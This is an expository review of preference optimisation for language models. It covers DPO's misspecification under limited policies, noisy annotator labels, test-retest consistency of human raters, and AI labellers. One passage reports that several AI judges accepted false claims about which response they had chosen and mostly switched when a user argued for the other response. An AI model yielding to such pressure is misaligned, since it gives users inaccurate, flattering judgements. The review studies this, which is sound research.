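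It is also debatable how much strong preferences should count. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families. Under Borda count, the assistant would follow the majority and leave the grants out, although the information matters enormously to the few who need it. If it maximised average reward, it would mention them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Borda count already gives annotators a reason to misreport what they want.

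*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats average welfare as one of several aims, alongside limiting harm and resisting strategic labelling. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Some of the conflict comes from using a single policy for all users. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, two types of user are equally common, and each values only the response that the other does not. Any single policy earns half of the possible reward, while a policy that is given the user's type earns all of it.

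Giving each user a separate policy doesn't help when the conflict is within one annotator or one set of instructions. An annotator who was tired on Tuesday may not want the standard they used that day to count. A developer who collects labels for helpfulness and harmlessness probably doesn't want to average the two when a user asks for help with a crime, because the helpfulness of an answer could outweigh its harm. The intended reward in that case is a rule about which standard applies to which prompt, and the developer can't learn that rule from labels that don't record the standard used.

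## Theory: limited models and limited data

The results so far assume that the tuned policy can give any response any probability, and most also assume unlimited labels. A real language model has a limited number of parameters, and changing them to favour one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation alone can make DPO lower the intended reward, even with unlimited labels from annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

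### A policy with one parameter

Their example has three responses with intended rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has probability one third and the average reward is 1. Raising θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1, and lowering it does the opposite. The probability of response 3 always lies between the other two, so no value of θ can make it the least likely response, even though it has the lowest reward.

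At β = 1, the implied rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a constant. Each pair on its own would lead DPO to a different θ:

| Pair | Intended reward gap | θ that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 is better by 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 is better by 2 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 is better by 1 | 1 |

No policy here fits every pair exactly, so DPO has to compromise between pairs, and it gives more weight to those that appear more often in the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO minimises a sum over pairs of the KL divergence between the annotators' choice probabilities and those the policy implies, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. If some policy did fit every pair exactly, the weights would make no difference.

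They compared responses 1 and 2 five times, 2 and 3 five times, and 1 and 3 fifty times. The last row of the table shows the value of θ that maximises the intended objective at β = 1.

| Method | Comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | θ | Probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
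| AuxDPO | either | −0.50 | 19%, 51%, 30% | 1.20 |
| Best possible θ | – | −1.0 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 1.42 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO makes the best response the least likely, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. The resulting policy fails all four standards of recovery, although no annotator has made a mistake. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not help.

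With balanced counts, the two pairs that contain response 2 both push θ below zero and together outweigh the third pair, but θ still moves less than halfway to its best value. If each of those two pairs has five comparisons, the order reverses once the pair of responses 1 and 3 has more than about 18. IPO also fails on the unbalanced counts, though less badly, with an average reward of 0.97.

Counts of 5, 5 and 50 would be unlikely if the developer drew both responses at random from this reference policy, because the three pairs would then be equally likely. They could arise if another model wrote the responses or someone filtered the pairs.

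### Whether noise helps or hurts

Suppose annotators now flip labels by mistake at a constant rate ε. At θ = 0, where training starts, the flips multiply the push from every pair by 1 − 2ε. The relative sizes of the pushes stay the same, so θ moves in the same direction but not as far. With ε = 0.2 and the unbalanced counts, θ settles at 0.24 instead of 0.40, and the average reward rises from 0.90 to 0.93. With balanced counts, the reward falls from 1.17 to 1.09.

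Flipping labels at a constant rate therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit. Robust DPO, which reconstructs the loss on clean labels, would bring the unbalanced policy back down to 0.90. The correction works as intended, but training on clean labels moves this policy in the wrong direction.

Label flips can change the direction if their rate differs between pairs. At the starting point, flipping a pair's labels at rate ε has the same effect as multiplying its number of comparisons by 1 − 2ε. With clean labels, counts of 5, 5 and 15 give the right order. If annotators flip more than about 9% of the labels on the pairs with response 2, and none on the other pair, DPO reverses that order. In the original example, flipping more than 32% of the labels on the pair 1–3 alone would correct the order.

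### Auxiliary variables

AuxDPO, the remedy from Gopalan and colleagues, adds an offset to the implied reward of each response and learns the offsets together with the policy. Without a restriction, the offsets could fit all the labels and leave the policy where it started. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that could be added to the reward without changing the direction in which reinforcement learning first moves the policy away from the reference.

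In the example, this means that responses 1 and 2 must get the same number. The intended rewards then split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy can express the first part by setting θ to −0.5. The auxiliary numbers account for the rest, the fact that responses 1 and 2 are both better than 3 by more than the policy can express. The fifty comparisons of 1 with 3 no longer push θ up, and θ no longer depends on how many times each pair was compared.

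AuxDPO still gets only halfway to the best θ. Its guarantee requires β to be large enough to keep the policy close to the reference, where a linear approximation is accurate, and β = 1 is too small for that here.

Gopalan and colleagues also trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on some of the test's questions instead, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

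It is unclear whether these gains come from the mechanism in the example. AuxDPO learns two numbers per labelled pair. An eight-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so usually only zeros satisfy the restriction exactly. The implementation replaces the restriction with a penalty on each batch of data and deliberately keeps the numbers from shrinking to zero. The numbers might then also absorb some mistaken labels, but the experiments don't test this.

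### When a separate reward model does better

A separate reward model that can give each of the three responses any score would learn rewards of 1, 2 and 0, regardless of the counts. Reinforcement learning with those rewards would then find the best θ. This advantage disappears if the reward model is itself too limited.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches for rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. It bounds how much intended reward the tuned policy loses compared with the best policy, given n labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and a KL-penalty term that both methods share. The last column covers the case where the best reward the model can represent is off by at most m on any response.

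| Method | Reward can be represented | Reward cannot be represented |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then optimisation | √(d_R / n) | √(d_R / n) + 2m |
| DPO | d_P / (βn) | d_P / (βn) + the smaller of 2m and a multiple of βK |

K is the KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and the intended optimum. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and m is 0.1, the upper bound on the two-step method's loss never falls below 0.2, however many labels there are. If the developer lowers β in proportion to 1/√n as the dataset grows, both terms of DPO's bound approach zero.

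But Nika and colleagues assume that the policy family contains the intended optimum even when the reward family does not contain the intended reward. Taken literally, this assumption makes K zero. Their comparison doesn't cover the one-parameter example, which has the opposite problem. They also measure success by reward without the penalty. A developer who chose β to limit how far the model may move from the reference policy can't also lower β to reduce this error.

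Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods on the full objective, including the penalty, with unlimited labels:

| | Reward model can represent the reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | The two-step method is at least as good | Either can win |

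They argue that the policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score finished responses. The policy is a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token's probability has to reflect how good the possible continuations are.

This also affects how many labels DPO needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward for the first token. With n labels, a reward model fitted to be sparse has an error of order k · log d / n, while DPO's is of order d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. DPO can't reduce its error in the same way because the policy that maximises this simple reward is not itself simple.

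In small tests with GPT-2 Large, half of the layers were frozen to limit the policy. Reinforcement learning with the true reward then beat a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. When the reward model was limited instead, DPO did better. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, the separate reward model's advantage over DPO's implied reward appeared as the number of labels fell.

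### A few training steps on noisy labels

Developers usually stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study this early phase of training for DPO, IPO and related losses. They ask how often the tuned model's implied reward ranks a new pair of responses wrongly.

Their setting is closer to classification than to writing. Each prompt belongs to one of two groups, and the correct response is the single token "+" for one group and "−" for the other. The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and the points of each group cluster around a centre. Training is short enough that the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value. The recorded labels are either flipped at a constant rate ε or uncertain, meaning that the annotator chooses by the Bradley-Terry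 model with noise scale ω (the s of the earlier examples).

Early in training, the model moves in roughly the direction that separates the average "+" prompt from the average "−" prompt according to the labels. Constant flips shorten the distance between these averages by a factor of 1 − 2ε but leave its direction unchanged, apart from sampling error. With enough labels, uncorrected DPO therefore still learns which response is better. Im and Li prove that, for well-separated groups, the error rate is with high probability at most

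c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

where c is a constant and γ measures how tightly the points cluster. With d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponential factor is about 0.02 for γ = 0.1 and practically zero for γ = 0.5.

The flip rate ε does not appear in this bound, but the bound holds only if ε is below one half by a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log n / n). To keep the guarantee as ε rises, n must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the robust DPO bound. Near ε = 0.5, the expected error rate rises roughly linearly to one half. Im and Li obtain nearly the same guarantee for uncertain labels by converting the noise scale to an equivalent flip rate.

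Im and Li also expect the theorem to hold when the flip rate varies between labels, with the average rate replacing the single one. This can't be right if the rate depends on the type of prompt. Suppose the prompts fall into two equal groups, and annotators never err on the first but err 60% of the time on the second. The average flip rate is 30%, but most labels in the second group are wrong.

For their tests on language models, they used datasets from Anthropic in which a model accepts or rejects statements about its own behaviour. They flipped up to half of the labels, fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged ten runs. On "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's internal representations of the two groups of statements lie far apart, accuracy fell little until the flip rate was fairly high. On "desire to remove safety precautions", where they lie closer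 together, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups most and was the most robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model ranked lowest on both. These results support the theory for two-way judgements, but the tests didn't measure the quality of longer responses.

### What consistency means for recorded labels

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates error from a limited model from error due to preferences no reward can represent. It measures success by *contextual preference accuracy*, which is how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other response's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy.

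Wills and colleagues first consider a predictor that can treat each pair separately, without assigning a reward to each response. For such a predictor, minimising DPO's logistic loss also maximises this accuracy, a property called consistency. If the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by Δ, the accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √(2Δ). For example, if the excess loss is 0.02, the accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best possible. They present both results as standard facts about logistic loss, which they apply to DPO.

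DPO, however, has to assign each response a single implied reward, so its predicted log-odds must add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 2. The *triangle-curl* is the average squared amount by which the recorded preferences break this rule, over random sets of three responses. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. With an unrestricted reward, DPO's excess loss is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If all preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the excess loss also has a lower bound, so a larger network can't remove this part of the error. Limited data adds estimation error, which a larger network can increase.

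The theory doesn't model noise separately, and "preferred" means what the recorded labels favour. But labels flipped by mistake can create triangle-curl by themselves. For example, if an annotator with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three responses follows the Bradley-Terry model but flips 20% of her labels, the recorded log-odds are 0.57 for each gap of 1 and 0.99 for the gap of 2, which is less than the 1.14 that the two smaller gaps add up to. If the dataset samples the responses equally, the bound allows a loss of about 2 percentage points of accuracy. The actual loss is zero, because flipping labels at a constant rate doesn't change the order that DPO learns.

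High accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. In the earlier tax example, DPO ranks the readable simplification above the correct explanation. Since annotators favoured the correct explanation in only 51% of those comparisons, the mistake lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Wills and colleagues also caution that accuracy doesn't show that the model writes better responses, since both responses in a pair can become less likely.

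### What a developer can check

A developer can test whether the pair counts matter by giving some types of pair more weight and training again. If there are enough labels, the policy is unrestricted and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the implied rewards should stay the same. In the one-parameter example, they would reverse. A change larger than the variation between repeated runs means that at least one of the three assumptions fails, but it doesn't show which one or which weights are right.

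A practitioner can compare DPO's implied reward with a separate reward model on labels that neither was trained on. If the reward model predicts them better, the policy is probably too limited or was trained on too few labels. This test uses recorded labels, so it can't detect an error that the annotators make consistently.

The separation that Im and Li recommend measuring is easy to compute before training, but flipped labels mix the two groups and multiply the measured distance by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40%, the measured distance between well-separated groups is a fifth of its true value. Triangle-curl requires several labels for each pair among three responses, since a single label makes every preference look certain. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work, and even a good one couldn't show whether flips or disagreements between annotators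 had caused the curl.

The flip rate cannot be observed without the test pairs or further assumptions discussed earlier. The distance m between the intended reward and the closest one the reward model can represent is also unobservable. A reward model may fit the recorded labels perfectly and still have a large m, because m depends on what the annotator would want on reflection.

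## Measurements: how often annotators repeat their choices

A developer can check how consistent annotators are by showing them some pairs twice. Researchers who build language datasets rarely do this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and 15 did not make clear how much time passed between the two judgements.

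The delay matters because an annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it. Two of the 56 papers compared different delays, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the delay grew. Annotators may have forgotten their earlier answers, or their standards may have changed. If forgetting were the only cause, consistency should stop falling once no annotator remembers her earlier answers.

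### Two retests

Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own test, in which crowdworkers labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen crowdworkers completed both rounds of four tasks, with 50 texts per task. They judged whether a post was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything. They gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases.

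Individual scores ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless people can't explain this result. An earlier study of hate speech, on the same platform and with a similar delay, found 74.5%. However, Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts that the original annotators had disagreed about, so people probably repeat their labels more often on ordinary texts. The labels also describe single texts, whereas preference optimisation uses choices between two responses.

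*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of such choices. Its 87 participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer with access to stored facts about the participant and the other without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%).

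Participants chose the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley-Terry model predicts that weaker preferences will be repeated less often. But with a sample this small, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if preference strength made no difference.

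The study then tested its reward models only on pairs labelled "much better", because those labels were more repeatable. This is reasonable for a test, but removing the slight preferences from a training set would also remove many of the contradictory labels that DPO needs.

### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose an annotator has a fixed answer to every pair, and each recorded label reverses it independently with probability ε. Two labels for the same pair agree if neither is reversed or if both are:

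agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for the flip rate gives

ε = ( 1 − √( 2 · agreement − 1 ) ) / 2

For 68% agreement, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, so ε = 0.2. The table gives ε, calculated with this formula, for the retests with two possible answers.

| Judgement and delay | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat responses, three days | 68.0% | 20% |
| Chat responses first called "much better" | 73.9% | 15% |
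| Chat responses first called "slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% |
| Offensive or not, two weeks | 74.4% | 15% |
| Refers to something or not, two weeks | 80.5% | 11% |

These estimates are rough. With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 57% to 77% agreement, which corresponds to a flip rate between 13% and 32%. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people.

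The formula also misleads when its assumptions fail. An annotator who never slips, but who prefers one response only 80% of the time, also agrees with herself 68% of the time. Ordinary DPO would learn her preference correctly, but robust DPO with ε = 0.2 would learn that she always prefers that response. So if slips are independent and equally common on every pair, the implied rate is only an upper limit on ε.

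If annotators are more consistent on some pairs than others, the formula underestimates how often they depart from their usual answers. Suppose an annotator always gives the same answer on 36% of pairs and picks at random on the rest. She agrees with herself on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 68%. Picking at random means a flip rate of 50%, so her average flip rate over all pairs is 32%, while the formula gives 20%.

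Memory has a similar effect. If an annotator remembers and repeats a fifth of her first answers, an overall agreement of 68% means she made the same choice on only 60% of the other pairs, which implies a flip rate of 28%.

The tie option has the opposite effect. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could also answer "about the same", and changing from a preference to a tie counts as a mismatch. In the main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If the repeats had the same share, about 14 of the 24 mismatches were ties and 10 were reversals. Excluding the ties would raise agreement to 84% and lower the implied flip rate to 9%.

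A reward model's accuracy can exceed retest agreement, because a retest compares two noisy labels while a prediction is compared with only one. At a flip rate of 15%, a model that always knew the annotator's fixed answer would match 85% of her labels. The study describes its model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% agreement on strong preferences, but the model could improve by more than the gap between those two figures.

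### Repeats in existing datasets

Some datasets contain repeats by accident, such as the PRISM ratings mentioned earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two of these scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's own scores. This produced 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt inconsistently. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four categories, each with its own proposed treatment:

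| Category | Meaning | Proposed treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference | Exclude the label or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | She forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | She misreads the response or the task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
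| Genuine preference | She has real views, though they may not be settled | Train on the label | 1 |

The 44 cases do not show how common inconsistency is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement, since they called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference behind the scores. For example, one person scored a correct answer about burying a geocache at 89 points and later at 15, but she may have made a slip.

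Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual questions. They classified no other cases this way. They take this pattern as support for the taxonomy, but the type of content was one of the things they considered when assigning the categories, so the pattern partly reflects how they classified the cases.

They also report broader rates of inconsistency: 19.9% of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM, and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. These figures do not measure test-retest agreement. In PRISM, the two ratings in a pair could concern different replies to similar prompts, and someone who scores different replies differently may be consistent. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same reply.

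No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. According to the appendix, 27% of the comparisons on these four pairs differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. These comparisons make up about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies.

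In the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, people's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One pair asked, in different words, how to manipulate the boron in a nuclear reactor while disabling its safety systems. The two prompts' average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, and one person rated them 100 and 0. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. Wording can therefore affect judgements of harm, although some of the differences might have appeared even if people had rated the same wording twice.

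### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation with groups of five annotators, in which a prompt counts as harmful if most of the group rate it above 50. Compared with groups drawn from all annotators, groups drawn from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and groups drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11.

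Ghafouri and colleagues also measure consistency without repeated judgements. For each annotator and type of harm, they calculate how much her ratings vary across different prompts of that type, then divide this by the variation among an equal number of her ratings chosen at random. An annotator who rates every prompt about self-harm at around 90 looks consistent, while one who rates a question about warning signs at 10 and a request for methods at 95 looks inconsistent, even if she would give the same ratings tomorrow.

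This could also explain why the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. They interpret the gap as evidence that inconsistency makes annotators more permissive, but someone who considers only the worst prompts harmful will also have a lower average and more varied ratings. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators affects safety labels, but not that unstable annotators distort them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

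Screening people in advance would be difficult because demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in this measure among 97 annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues instead recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a 5% repetition rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Twenty repeats are enough to identify an annotator who answers at random, because she would match her earlier choices on 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time. But twenty repeats can't reliably distinguish an annotator with 70% agreement from one with 80%.

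### When annotators don't notice that their choice has changed

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for an explanation showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The workers did not object in 182 of 200 cases (91%).

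One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. On the next page she saw the other explanation, with its claim that Lucifer was itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu used language models to sort the explanations by the response they described, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Cases | Share |
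|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response she had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu concludes that preferences depend on how researchers ask for them, but an annotator's failure to notice a swap doesn't show that her original choice was unstable. The experiment tests whether she recognises the response she chose, while a retest checks whether she would choose it again. She could forget the text and still pick the same response every time, or remember it and later change her mind. Wu did not retest anyone, and leaves the stability of preferences for future work.

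The explanations suggest that many participants still knew which response they preferred. In 69 cases, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice, so they may have barely read the new page. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The 42 explanations that fitted the swapped response are better evidence of instability, because these participants gave reasons for a response they had just rejected. But a person can praise a response without preferring it to the alternative, which the page did not show.

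The result makes it less reliable to catch wrong clicks by displaying each choice immediately and asking the annotator to confirm it. If the page shows only the recorded winner, she may well approve the wrong one. Showing both responses, with the winner marked, should work better. The check could also influence her later answers. Wu cites an experiment in which people who had accepted a swapped choice between two faces carried the false preference into later choices.

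### Disagreement between people

When two annotators choose different necklace answers, they may want different things, or they may share a weak preference and waver. If everyone had the same preferences and wavered equally, two people would agree as often as one person repeats her own choice. Any disagreement between people beyond how often one person changes her own answer must come from lasting differences between them.

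For choices between two options, this relationship is exact. Let p be the probability that a particular person chooses response A. If her two answers are independent, then on average over all pairs,

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 · (variance of p between people)

Abercrombie and colleagues measured how often annotators agreed with themselves and with one another on the same texts. The last column of the table divides the rate at which annotators contradict themselves by the rate at which they contradict one another. Two of the tasks have three possible labels, but the comparison works the same way.

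| Task | Same person | Different people | Disagreement that wavering could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Positive, negative or objective | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |

Two people disagree about whether a text is offensive 31.7% of the time. The same person, asked twice, contradicts herself 25.6% of the time, so lasting differences between people account for only 6.1 percentage points. By the formula, people's probabilities of calling a given text offensive have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The gap between the two rates was largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, although Abercrombie and colleagues had expected more lasting disagreement about offence and sentiment than about language.

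They also hoped that the two measures would show why people disagree about a text. If annotators disagreed with each other but each repeated their own choices, that would suggest a difference of opinion. If they also changed their own choices, that would suggest an ambiguous text. To test this, two experts labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts often disagreed with each other, and their labels had no significant relationship with either measure. Comparing the two measures can show how much disagreement persists, but this study found no evidence that it shows the cause.

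Another task produced nearly the opposite result. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they repeated 24 judgements each of overall similarity, meaning and form. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, whereas ratings by different people were that close in only 78% to 84% of comparisons. With 24 repeats, the true rate of larger changes could still be as high as about 12%, but most of the larger disagreements between people appear to be lasting.

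A developer therefore can't use the amount of wavering on one task to explain disagreement on another. For example, according to Wu, Anthropic's researchers disagreed with HH-RLHF's annotators 37% of the time. Wavering could explain 86% of that disagreement if the annotators repeated their choices 68% of the time, as in the chat retest, but only 53% if they repeated them 80.5% of the time, as in the task about words such as "it". Neither figure is reliable for HH-RLHF, because its pairs may be easier or harder to judge.

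Wu infers from the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators that 10–15% of the labels are noise. The formula for flip rates puts the noise at about 25% if both groups want the same thing and are equally noisy, and at 37% if the researchers never make mistakes. Wu's own participants agreed with the dataset's labels even less often, in 56.1% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences raises the same problem. Wu cites their finding that annotators' preferences diverge in more than 30% of examples. One cause they identified is a difference in length, which can divide people with different tastes but can also make a single person waver. If four annotators each had a 90% chance of preferring the same response, at least one would dissent on 34% of pairs. If the chance were 75%, at least one would dissent on 68% of pairs, including 21% that split two against two. When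 each annotator labels a pair only once, the labels can't show whether people disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. The developer needs to know which, because collecting more labels can average out inconsistency but can't settle a difference in values.

### AI labellers

Some developers use language models instead of people to label pairs. A model that runs without random sampling will usually repeat its answer to the same question, so high test-retest agreement is weak evidence that its judgements are reliable. Asking for the same judgement in different ways is more informative.

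Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' price estimates are consistent in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of someone's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In separate questions, they asked the models to compare two offers and estimate how much the price of one would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. If a model's answers are consistent, both methods should give the same difference in value between two offers.

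Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, which reduces random variation. In 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods still disagreed by more than sampling error could explain. In 2% to 12.5%, they clearly produced opposite preferences between the offers. More repetition would measure these contradictions more precisely but would not remove them. The study did not test judgements of chatbot responses, but a model that scores responses one at a time might likewise produce different labels from one that compares them directly.

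Wu also tested whether AI judges notice a reversed choice. Fifteen models, released mostly in 2024 and 2025, each compared 200 pairs of responses. Wu then thanked each model for choosing the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%.

The models could still see their earlier answers, so many may only have checked the text. When Wu had them give their first choice without reasoning, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu described the choice correctly but argued for the other response, the median model switched to that response 91.4% of the time. A follow-up question meant to check an AI label can therefore change it.

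A stable AI judge can also disagree systematically with the people it stands in for. On the clear preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the response written with their personal information 45.0% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67.2% of the time, even though the researchers showed it each pair in both orders.

### What a repeat cannot reveal

Repeating a comparison can't detect an influence that is the same both times. Suppose an annotator has no preference and always clicks the response on the left. She agrees with herself 100% of the time if the order stays the same, and never if the developer reverses the order of every repeat.

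Position can affect people's choices even when they are unaware of it. Wu describes a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Qiu and colleagues reversed the order of the responses in their repeats, so the high agreement they found can't be due to position.

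To detect other influences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest similar checks, such as rewording the question or comparing an annotator's answers to related questions. They recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find out whether annotators interpret "helpful" differently. The consistency checks miss any mistake that an annotator makes every time.

When an annotator's two answers differ, the repeat doesn't show which one is closer to her intended reward. The developer could show her the pair a third time, tell her that she has chosen each response once, and ask which choice she stands by. The developer should not present either one as her real choice, because Wu's participants often defended whichever response the page listed as their choice.

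## Experiments: adding noise to labels and correcting for it

The retests in the previous section implied flip rates of roughly 10% to 30%, with wide margins of error. To test how such error rates affect a tuned model, researchers take labels they regard as correct, reverse a known share, and train on the result.

### Damage at different noise rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used DPO to tune a 770-million-parameter language model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences supplied the correct labels and judged the results, so its score stands in for the intended reward. They measured the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the tuned model's response scored higher than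 the reference policy's.

The experiments used three kinds of noise. Random noise reverses each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise samples the winner from the Bradley-Terry model, so close pairs get more wrong labels than clear ones. Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each response's score before the comparison, which imitates an inaccurate reward model. In each case, the noise rate is the share of labels that contradict the large model.

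Gao and colleagues found that adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Their abstract gives only the 30-point figure, which is easy to mistake for a general rule. They also list noise rates from earlier studies, which range from 15% to about 41%. Most of those datasets would fall in the range where added noise has the smaller effect.

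Theory suggests a curve of this shape. In the bounds described earlier, n labels with a flip rate of ε are worth (1 − 2ε)² · n clean ones. That is 36% of n at a flip rate of 20%, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and nothing at 50%. If a small part of the data is enough to teach the model most of what it can learn, performance falls slowly at first and then sharply as the flip rate approaches 50%. Even at 45% noise, the tuned model beat the reference policy on more than half of the prompts.

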